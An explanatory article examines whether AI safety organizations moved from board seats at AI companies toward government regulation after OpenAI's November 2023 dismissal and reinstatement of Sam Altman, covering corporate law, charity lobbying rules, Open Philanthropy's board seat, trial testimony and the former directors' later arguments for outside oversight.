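# The shift of AI safety strategy from company board seats to government regulation after 2023

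## Two ways to influence an AI company

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The charities and donors who work on it have tried to influence AI companies in two ways. One is from inside the company, through a board seat or founding documents that commit it to something besides profit. The other is from outside, through government measures such as laws, public testing bodies and legal duties to disclose information.

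On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave en masse, investors pressed for his return, and by 22 November the company had agreed to take him back under a largely new board (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). According to one account, safety organizations concluded from this defeat that board seats and charters do not work, and shifted their money and staff to influencing governments instead.

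The reasoning behind that account appeared in print within a week. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued that a company that wants both safety and sales will eventually have to choose between them, and that commercial pressure usually wins. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government spent decades offering software makers voluntary frameworks that most people in the field now regard as a failure. They concluded that if society wants to slow AI down, it will need binding government rules. Their article is about what should happen, and it contains no evidence that any funder or charity changed course. It also mentions voluntary commitments that the White House had already obtained and an executive order it had already issued, so the government was working on AI before the OpenAI board met.

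Safety organizations may have moved toward government for reasons other than the board fight, and they may have taken up policy work without giving up on companies.

### The inside route

A governance seat is a place on a company's board, or on a body that appoints its board, that someone holds to influence the company's conduct on safety. The holder's powers depend mostly on state law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware law.

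The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the direction of its board, which acts by majority vote of the directors present. On a board of six with all present, four votes can dismiss a chief executive (unless the bylaws provide otherwise) and appoint another. A single vote can do neither, although a company's certificate of incorporation may give a particular director extra votes if someone negotiates for them. Boards also approve budgets, executive pay and strategic decisions such as a sale of the company, which is why venture capital firms, as Fan and Nguyen note, ordinarily insist on board seats when they invest. A safety funder with a seat has the same kind of influence but uses it for a different purpose. Some major transactions also require the stockholders' consent.

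A lone director does have one considerable power, the right to inspect the company's records. The Delaware Code allows this for any purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the state's Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A stockholder who makes the same request carries the burden of proof for most records and can see fewer documents, mainly minutes, papers that went to the board and recent financial statements. The company may redact anything in them that is unrelated to the stated purpose. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes the access of a director with a proper purpose as "virtually unfettered".

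Directors have less power in practice than their legal rights suggest, because they have to know that information exists before they can ask for it, and most of what they know about a company comes from its managers. The law allows for this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. A chief executive who is not candid can therefore leave a board with little idea of when to use its legal powers.

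Someone who joins an ordinary company's board to slow down a profitable product is in a weak position. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can also usually remove a director without giving a reason.

A charter is meant to fix this. Here the word means a company's founding or governing documents that bind it to a mission beyond profit. A charter can give directors a lawful reason to put the mission ahead of earnings and change who chooses the directors, for example by reserving some seats for holders of a special class of stock. It also stays in force when a director leaves. AI companies have relied on two arrangements, which people often confuse.

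**Nonprofit control** gives a charity's board the final say over a profit-making company. OpenAI adopted a version in 2019, when it created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay limited returns. The charity controlled the subsidiary, which had a legal duty to uphold the charity's mission. Investors could not vote to remove the charity's directors. Since a charity has no owners, the outside check on its board comes mainly from the state attorney general, who oversees charitable assets.

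A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company. Its stockholders normally elect the board, as in any other company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

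That duty is hard for outsiders to enforce. Directors owe no direct duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its own documents require publication. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balancing duty, so a member of the public who believes that an AI company has neglected safety cannot sue under this statute.

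Delaware's first ruling on these directors' duties came on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the form became available. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes a private company that borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests, and that the law protects them if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. It dismissed the suit. The ruling should reassure a board that wants to forgo money for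 safety. But the plaintiffs had complained about money, so it remains untested whether a stockholder could force an unwilling board to take its public benefit seriously, and the breadth of the protection makes that look difficult.

Nonprofit control determines who makes a company's decisions, while public benefit status specifies what they must consider. A company can have both, but neither binds the staff and investors it depends on. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but staff and investors could still leave.

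### The outside route

The simplest regulatory instrument is a statute, which can require or forbid something for every company above some threshold and penalize violations. The relevant companies are frontier developers, those that train the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact threshold varies by law. A director can bind only one company, and only while they have the votes. A statute also applies to competitors that never offered anyone a board seat, which matters because a cautious board constantly worries that a less cautious rival will take its customers.

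A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Unless the law gives it power to compel developers, it can test only the models they agree to share, so its access is weaker than that of a director with a right to the company's records. But it can compare models from several companies, and its staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a company director would not normally have.

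Mandated transparency is a legal duty to publish safety plans and test results, or to report serious incidents. Directors may read a great deal of this information but can disclose very little of it. A director who finds an alarming test result can raise it with colleagues and call for a vote. If the vote fails, the director is still bound by confidentiality and must stay quiet or resign. A disclosure law requires the company to share the information with people who have no obligations to it, even if the board objects.

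Regulators see less of a company's decisions as they are being made than directors do. A director can learn of a planned release, a cut to the safety budget or a quarrel among the executives while the board can still act on it. A regulator mostly sees what companies must disclose by law, in the form and at the time the law requires. Investigators who can demand documents can learn more, but they generally arrive after something has gone wrong. Laws are also slow to pass and can be repealed. In the United States, a state law risks pre-emption by a federal rule that bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject.

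The two routes can also overlap. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards, which would use a statute to strengthen directors. A funder who paid for a campaign to pass such a law would be doing policy work because they still believed in company governance, so the grant would belong in both categories.

### Why charities set up separate advocacy arms

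Tax law limits how much most American charities can lobby. Most are exempt under section 501(c)(3), which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income but forbids the charity to make lobbying a substantial part of its work. In 1983, after a group called Taxation With Representation had sought to lobby with deductible gifts, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress may decline to pay for lobbying with public money. The court reasoned that a deduction works much like a public grant toward the gift. It also noted that a group could run two organizations, a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(4) that can lobby as much as it likes but whose donors get no deduction. The two must be separately incorporated and keep records showing that deductible gifts do not pay for the lobbying.

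"Substantial" is vague, and by default the tax authority, the IRS, considers all the circumstances, including staff time and spending. Charities that want certainty can choose a formula instead. The sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows a charity that spends $10 million a year on its mission to use $650,000 of it for lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, so a charity that spends $100 million may use only 1 percent of it for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it greatly exceeds the limit over a four-year period.

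According to the IRS, a charity that loses its exemption by lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4). An organization that expects to lobby heavily therefore has good reason to set up a separate 501(c)(4) early. The Center for AI Safety, for example, describes itself as a 501(c)(3) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) (Center for AI Safety, 2025).

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor or family, face a stricter rule. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists any payment to influence legislation as taxable. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

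A 501(c)(3) may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A 501(c)(4) may do some campaign work as long as this is not its primary activity, and it can have ties to political action committees, which exist to spend money on elections. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI safeguards, has ties to three such committees, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

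These rules affect how much anyone can learn from public records. The IRS defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, which excludes advice to a safety institute, comments on an agency's draft rule and educational work on policy. A charity can therefore do extensive work with government and report almost no lobbying. A new 501(c)(4) is a clearer sign that an organization plans to work on bills, and its founding can be dated. However, its donors can generally stay anonymous, so its funding is harder to trace than a foundation's published grants.

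### Three checks on cause and effect

The first check on any supposed case of the shift is whether the organization made its decision before 17 November 2023, because such a decision cannot be a response to the board fight. The relevant date is when the organization decided, which may be months before the press release, the first grant or the opening of a new office.

The next piece of evidence is the reason the organization gave at the time. People who explain a decision years later tend to borrow from whatever story has since become familiar, and by 2024 the board fight was very familiar. Contemporary statements can also be incomplete, because a funder may prefer not to criticize a company it still hopes to influence. If a 2023 announcement doesn't mention OpenAI, that is therefore only moderate evidence against the claim.

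The last check is whether money or staff moved. A shift from companies to government should show up as a decrease on the company side as well as an increase on the government side. If a funder's total budget doubled and its spending on both routes grew, it expanded its work rather than shifting from one route to the other. An empty board seat doesn't prove that a funder changed its strategy either, because the company may have stopped offering the seat.

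An invented case shows why all three are needed. Suppose that a foundation, the Alder Fund, has a representative on the board of an AI company. In June 2023, when legislators are asking for advice about chatbots almost weekly, the fund's trustees vote to open a policy office in Washington the following January. They advertise the posts in September. In November their representative loses a boardroom vote and resigns. The office opens on schedule, and a newspaper reports that the fund has turned to Washington after its boardroom defeat. Every date in the article is correct, but the defeat had nothing to do with the office. Either the June minutes or the September advertisements would show that the fund had planned the office before the defeat.

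Suppose that in December the trustees, angry about the vote, also doubled the office's budget. The defeat would then explain only the added half, and a reader who knew just the total couldn't tell how much of the money was due to the defeat.

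## Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, 2017 to 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. This is a rare case of a safety funder openly acquiring a board seat and publishing its reasons. OpenAI was then purely a charity, and it released ChatGPT more than five years later.

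### What the funder expected to get

The grant was $10 million a year for three years, for general support rather than a particular project. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with its own proposal, under which Karnofsky would become a director and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit the office about once a week.

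Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organizations that were both advancing AI research and explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the world. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fit best. It expected such organizations to give safety researchers a good place to work, make safety research respectable among other scientists, and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed near. Karnofsky meant to use the board seat to argue for basic research and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. More than six years before the board fight, he also meant to use it to argue for close study of the policy problems that AI might cause.

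Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of the grant, which by one critic's count exceeded all its other grants on AI safety combined. It explained that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. It was also comfortable with the amount because OpenAI had other sources of money. That was prudent, but it gave Open Philanthropy less leverage, since OpenAI had little to fear from losing a donor it didn't depend on.

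Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and more fully after three years, before deciding on any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two agreed about the risks. It already expected some disagreement, because OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely at its launch, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse.

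It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

One critic argued online in 2017 that the seat was a bad deal because it looked so cheap. OpenAI's backers had spoken of $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only about 3 percent of what OpenAI expected to have. The critic reasoned that nobody gives up a board seat for so little money, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a prominent safety funder. On this view, Open Philanthropy gave up more by lending its reputation than by giving the money.

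A defender of the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, later disputed that the board seat had been sold. He wrote that young organizations commonly offer seats to their major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation than a sale. People also disagreed about whether the money sped up AI development, though neither side could show what would have happened otherwise. The defender thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money and created its profit-making subsidiary sooner. Others replied that OpenAI would have had less money, or worse terms, while it was trying to produce its first impressive results.

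### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, and she and her brother had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research center that Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

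The published terms do not support treating Toner as the funder's second representative. The 2017 grant page described a role for Karnofsky personally and mentioned no right to choose his successor, and the three years of funding had ended in 2020. By the time of the board fight in November 2023, Open Philanthropy had had no executive of its own on the board for about two years. The directors who lost included someone with ties to the funder and similar concerns about AI, but the funder did not lose a seat it controlled.

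Little is public about what the seat achieved. The grant's defender said only in general terms that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand account, an employee of the funder thought the seat had led to good changes at OpenAI but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The funder's own first question, whether the partnership made a concrete difference, therefore has no detailed public answer. Other funders who wanted to learn from the grant had almost no evidence until November 2023, when the board failed publicly.

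Open Philanthropy's bargaining position had also weakened well before then. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that it invested another $10 billion in 2023. The second investment was more than 300 times the size of the 2017 grant.

### How a majority formed

Most of what is known about the preparations to remove Altman comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified under oath on 1 October 2025, before the trial. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

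Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. One was Shivon Zilis, who has children with Musk and who, according to Wang's report, stepped down after he launched his AI company, xAI. Six directors remained: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who had joined in 2018. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so Sutskever needed all three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Nobody had planned this majority, and new appointments could easily have ended it.

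At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

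In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at least once supported the idea. Weeks later, he joined her in voting Altman out.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. In its public statement, it accused him of a lack of candor but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen relay Brockman's account that she was the only manager who had known in advance. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

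By Saturday the press was quoting sources who said that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a proposal that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. He didn't know which company had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, though this is one participant's memory of a confused weekend two years earlier.

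On Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, making him the third person to lead OpenAI in three days. Murati, who had moved to rehire Altman, returned to her previous job.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all of them.

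Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president, but neither got a seat on the new board. Bret Taylor, the former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened, according to OpenAI (2023), and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

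The old board won some concessions. Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until the following March, and the charity still formally controlled the company. But two of the directors most concerned about safety had left, and Altman had regained the job from which the board had removed him.

### Why four votes were not enough

The directors reversed a decision that they were legally entitled to make because other people could make it too expensive to keep.

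The employees had the most direct means of doing this, because an AI company's value lies largely in the people who know how to build and run its models. Many also had a financial reason to act, since they held shares in a company that had become very valuable. Sutskever said no when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his own stake that weekend, but he was one of the best-paid people there, so his answer doesn't tell us much about the others.

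Microsoft removed most of the risk for employees who threatened to resign. Without it, they would have had to find new jobs or raise money for a new company, and some would presumably have hesitated. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI's success, supplied the computing power OpenAI relied on and, under the 2023 agreement, had broader rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. If Altman, Brockman and most of the staff had joined, Microsoft would have had much of what it needed to continue the work in a company that no charity controlled.

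At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Under nonprofit control, directors must at least be able to consider whether the mission would be better off without the company, even if saying so sounds extreme. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which it would be, though he was sure this was not one of them. Microsoft's announcement undercut the board's last resort, because letting OpenAI collapse would probably have moved its research to Microsoft instead of stopping it.

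The other investors could do less on their own. They could press for Altman's return and decline to put in more money. OpenAI spends heavily, so losing that money would have mattered a great deal. But the effect would have taken months, while the staff could leave within days.

Sutskever changed sides during the crisis and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported his explanation at the trial that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He still believed what he had written about Altman when he signed, or at least he has not since withdrawn it.

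### A weak structure or a badly run dismissal

There are two common explanations for the board's defeat. The first is that no board could have won, because nonprofit control cannot withstand combined pressure from investors and staff. The second is that the dispute was winnable, but these directors explained too little and lined up no allies. Buying another seat would waste a funder's money if the first explanation is right, but a funder might reasonably try again with better directors if the second is.

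On 8 December 2023, a committee of the new board engaged the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the first formal inquiry into Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It said they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI.

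The review warrants some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) also notes that OpenAI published a summary instead of the report itself, so outsiders can't see which evidence the firm relied on. Still, the summary includes a finding in the old board's favor, that its public statement accurately described its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

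Sutskever took part in the process, and his later testimony supports the criticism of it. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He worked with the staff every day but misjudged their reaction, testifying that he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". He had seen little of Toner or McCauley at the office except around board meetings, so the independent directors were in a poor position to correct him.

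The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo had also been checked less than its length suggests. He had taken much of it from Murati without verifying it. She had heard one allegation, about why Altman had left an earlier job, from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He did not speak to several others named in the memo because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo people for the directors to interview, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Publishing the memo would therefore not have been an easy way to win over the staff, because Altman's supporters could have disputed each claim and the board had done little to find out which ones were sound.

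The board also could not count on Murati, its main source. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In recorded testimony to the court, Murati said Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. The directors apparently took her for an ally, but within days of Altman's dismissal she had tried to rehire him and had signed the staff letter.

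All this is strong evidence of bad execution, but some of the errors came from the board's position. The directors kept their plans secret because they believed that Altman would defeat them if he found out. Secrecy prevented them from gauging staff opinion, warning Microsoft or interviewing most of the witnesses. A more open process might have produced better evidence and more allies, or the independent directors might have lost their majority before they could vote. Part-time directors will often face this choice between secrecy and openness when they suspect a chief executive who is popular with employees and controls most of what the board hears.

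Altman and Brockman could also reach the staff much more easily once the news was out than the directors could, because the directors had no comparable relationships with employees. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

Both explanations are partly right, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Poor preparation probably explains why the staff turned against the board so quickly and almost unanimously. But the board had no alternative after that because of how OpenAI had raised its money and whom it depended on. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to survive, but it would still have needed their cooperation and Microsoft's, which no charter could guarantee. The lessons the removed directors drew are more directly relevant to what safety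 organizations did next.

### How far safety was the cause

WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

The former directors testified about this in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, and largely agreed on the immediate cause. Toner said that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting live from the trial, recorded her saying that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the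 CEO was telling us".

Zilis, who had left before the dismissal and had no part in it, also described doubts about Altman's candor. Her example, which was unrelated to safety, was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They had disclosed the interest and did not vote on the deal, but she thought it was a strange bet on unproven technology.

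Altman denied the charge. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle who was right or whether the sworn testimony was accurate, and almost everyone involved had an interest in the outcome. Musk competes with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute. Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His criticism of Altman is more credible because it could have reduced the value of his own shares.

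WilmerHale's summary may separate trust from safety too neatly. McCauley connected the two when she testified that doubts were growing about whether the charity's board was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever reportedly told three directors before the dismissal that Altman should not have his "finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks). That remark appears in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The digest also says the directors had learned that the rules of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release, had been broken, and that Altman had not been forthcoming with them about it.

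The most specific safety allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that the lawyers' facts were true, and Musk's side was paying him. Sutskever's memo had also accused Altman of misleading Murati about what a colleague thought of the review. Sutskever had believed what Murati told him, and under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there.

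The trial record may understate the part that safety played in the dismissal. The judge told the lawyers at the start that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and they had reason to limit their questioning of the former directors to honesty and charitable duty. OpenAI's lawyers also had a motive to look beyond safety. In Sutskever's deposition, one of them asked about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage and the Amodeis' roles at Anthropic, the same set of relationships that Open Philanthropy had begun to disclose in 2017. Sutskever confirmed the family ties but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to the funder, and nothing in those answers indicated that Open Philanthropy had any part in the dismissal.

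The directors probably dismissed Altman because they did not trust what he told them, and concern about safety probably made this distrust seem intolerable to at least some of them. No evidence from the review or the trial shows that they dismissed him to stop a particular model. The board fight is therefore good evidence about whether OpenAI's directors could replace its chief executive against the wishes of its staff and its largest investor. It is much weaker evidence about whether a director could get a release delayed or a safety test repeated, which is closer to what Karnofsky joined the board to do.

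## What the removed directors and outside observers concluded

On 26 May 2024, six months after they left OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley published an article in The Economist about what they had learned from the board fight. They wrote that AI companies must not govern themselves and that governments should start regulating them. The article is probably the best-known statement of the lesson that supposedly turned safety organizations toward government.

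### The argument in The Economist

Toner and McCauley had joined OpenAI's board hoping the company could show others how to develop AI responsibly. They thought that if any company could govern itself safely, it was OpenAI, because a nonprofit controlled it. They relied on this premise to generalize from OpenAI to the whole industry. If the company with the strongest safeguards failed, those with weaker ones will presumably fail too.

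The former directors believed that Altman's conduct had long undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of the company's internal safety rules. Senior managers had privately told them that he had created "a toxic culture of lying" and had accused him of psychologically abusive behavior. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) also relayed these claims. By their account, the directors dismissed him to save the arrangement under which they were supposed to supervise him.

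Events after they left made the removed directors more pessimistic. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, they complained that OpenAI had not explained how the law firm WilmerHale reached its conclusions or shared the firm's report, even with its own staff. They also objected that Altman was back on the board and that several safety specialists had left. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team on the long-term risks of AI, were among those who left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

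Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They accepted that some companies sincerely try to be careful, but argued that nobody can enforce good intentions without outside oversight once a lot of money is at stake. They suggested that governments could start with transparency requirements and incident tracking. They also warned that leading companies might shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors, and said that Altman's calls for regulation might be self-serving.

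The weak point in the two directors' argument is the step from Altman's conduct to the profit motive. Most of what they said they had witnessed concerned his honesty, and an executive can also mislead the board of a charity that makes no money. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors concluded from staff memos that Altman was too untrustworthy for a job on which they thought humanity's future depended. Someone who agrees could decide that OpenAI only needed a different chief executive. The better evidence about profit comes from the days after the dismissal, when employees with valuable shares and an investor with billions at stake made it impractical to replace him.

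### The reply from OpenAI's new directors

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, answered in The Economist on 30 May. They rejected their predecessors' account, relying mainly on WilmerHale's review, which found that Altman had not been dismissed over product safety. They pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both given evidence to the review, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

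These points only partly answer the charge. Toner and McCauley's complaint was that Altman had made it impossible to supervise him, and they had not claimed that they dismissed him over a dangerous product. Toner said on a podcast that week that the four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). WilmerHale had also found a breakdown of trust, so its summary is closer to the former directors' account than the reply suggests. Altman's candor with the new directors is relevant, but he had good reason to keep them informed after the previous board dismissed him for lack of candor.

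Taylor and Summers also addressed Toner's complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the charge that the release was reckless, and it may explain why nobody thought to tell the board, but it does not show that the board was getting the information it needed. Toner gave another example in the podcast, saying Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

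The review has since become a weaker defense. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, said the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. He had confirmed that the new board received its findings only in oral briefings, and he said OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quoted a passage from the New Yorker investigation in which some board members said doubts about the report might require another inquiry.

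Mira Murati later supported one of the former directors' specific claims under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked if she believed him, she said no. This is one person's account, and Altman maintains that he is honest, but it concerns the kind of internal safety rule that Toner and McCauley said he had undermined.

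Taylor and Summers answered the claim that profit overwhelms self-governance by citing a new safety committee and a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Both are forms of self-governance, so they will reassure mainly people who already trust it. They also wrote that OpenAI supports "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence". Former and current directors had endorsed regulation in The Economist within a week of each other, which shows that supporting "regulation" in general terms commits them to little. Business Insider noted that Altman himself had said he favored an international regulator but was "super nervous about regulatory overreach".

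### The rules Toner asked for

Toner has argued for much the same measures ever since. In a 2024 TED talk, she said that AI companies should have to disclose what they are building, what it can do and how they manage the risks, and let outside auditors check their work. She also wanted them to report incidents, so that governments could learn from AI failures as they do from plane crashes. In September 2024 she told a US Senate subcommittee that employees who report problems at AI companies need better legal protection.

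Employees might need protection to criticize their company. The Decoder reported, for example, that OpenAI had used contracts that stopped former staff from criticizing it. Altman said he had not known about the clauses, although he had signed contracts that allowed them. OpenAI began removing the clauses.

Toner explained how audits might work in a radio interview in September 2026, after OpenAI had delayed a new model over safety concerns. In WBOI's transcript, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described independent groups that would read a company's internal documents to check that it does what it says. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had promised to admit such auditors voluntarily. Toner thought this left the auditors "a little bit at the mercy of the company" and that legal protections would help. When the interviewer objected that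 the company would still be paying the auditors, she replied that the government should at least certify them, and cited aviation and car safety as industries where such a system can work well. She wanted the strictest duties to fall on the largest companies at the frontier, to give smaller ones room to catch up.

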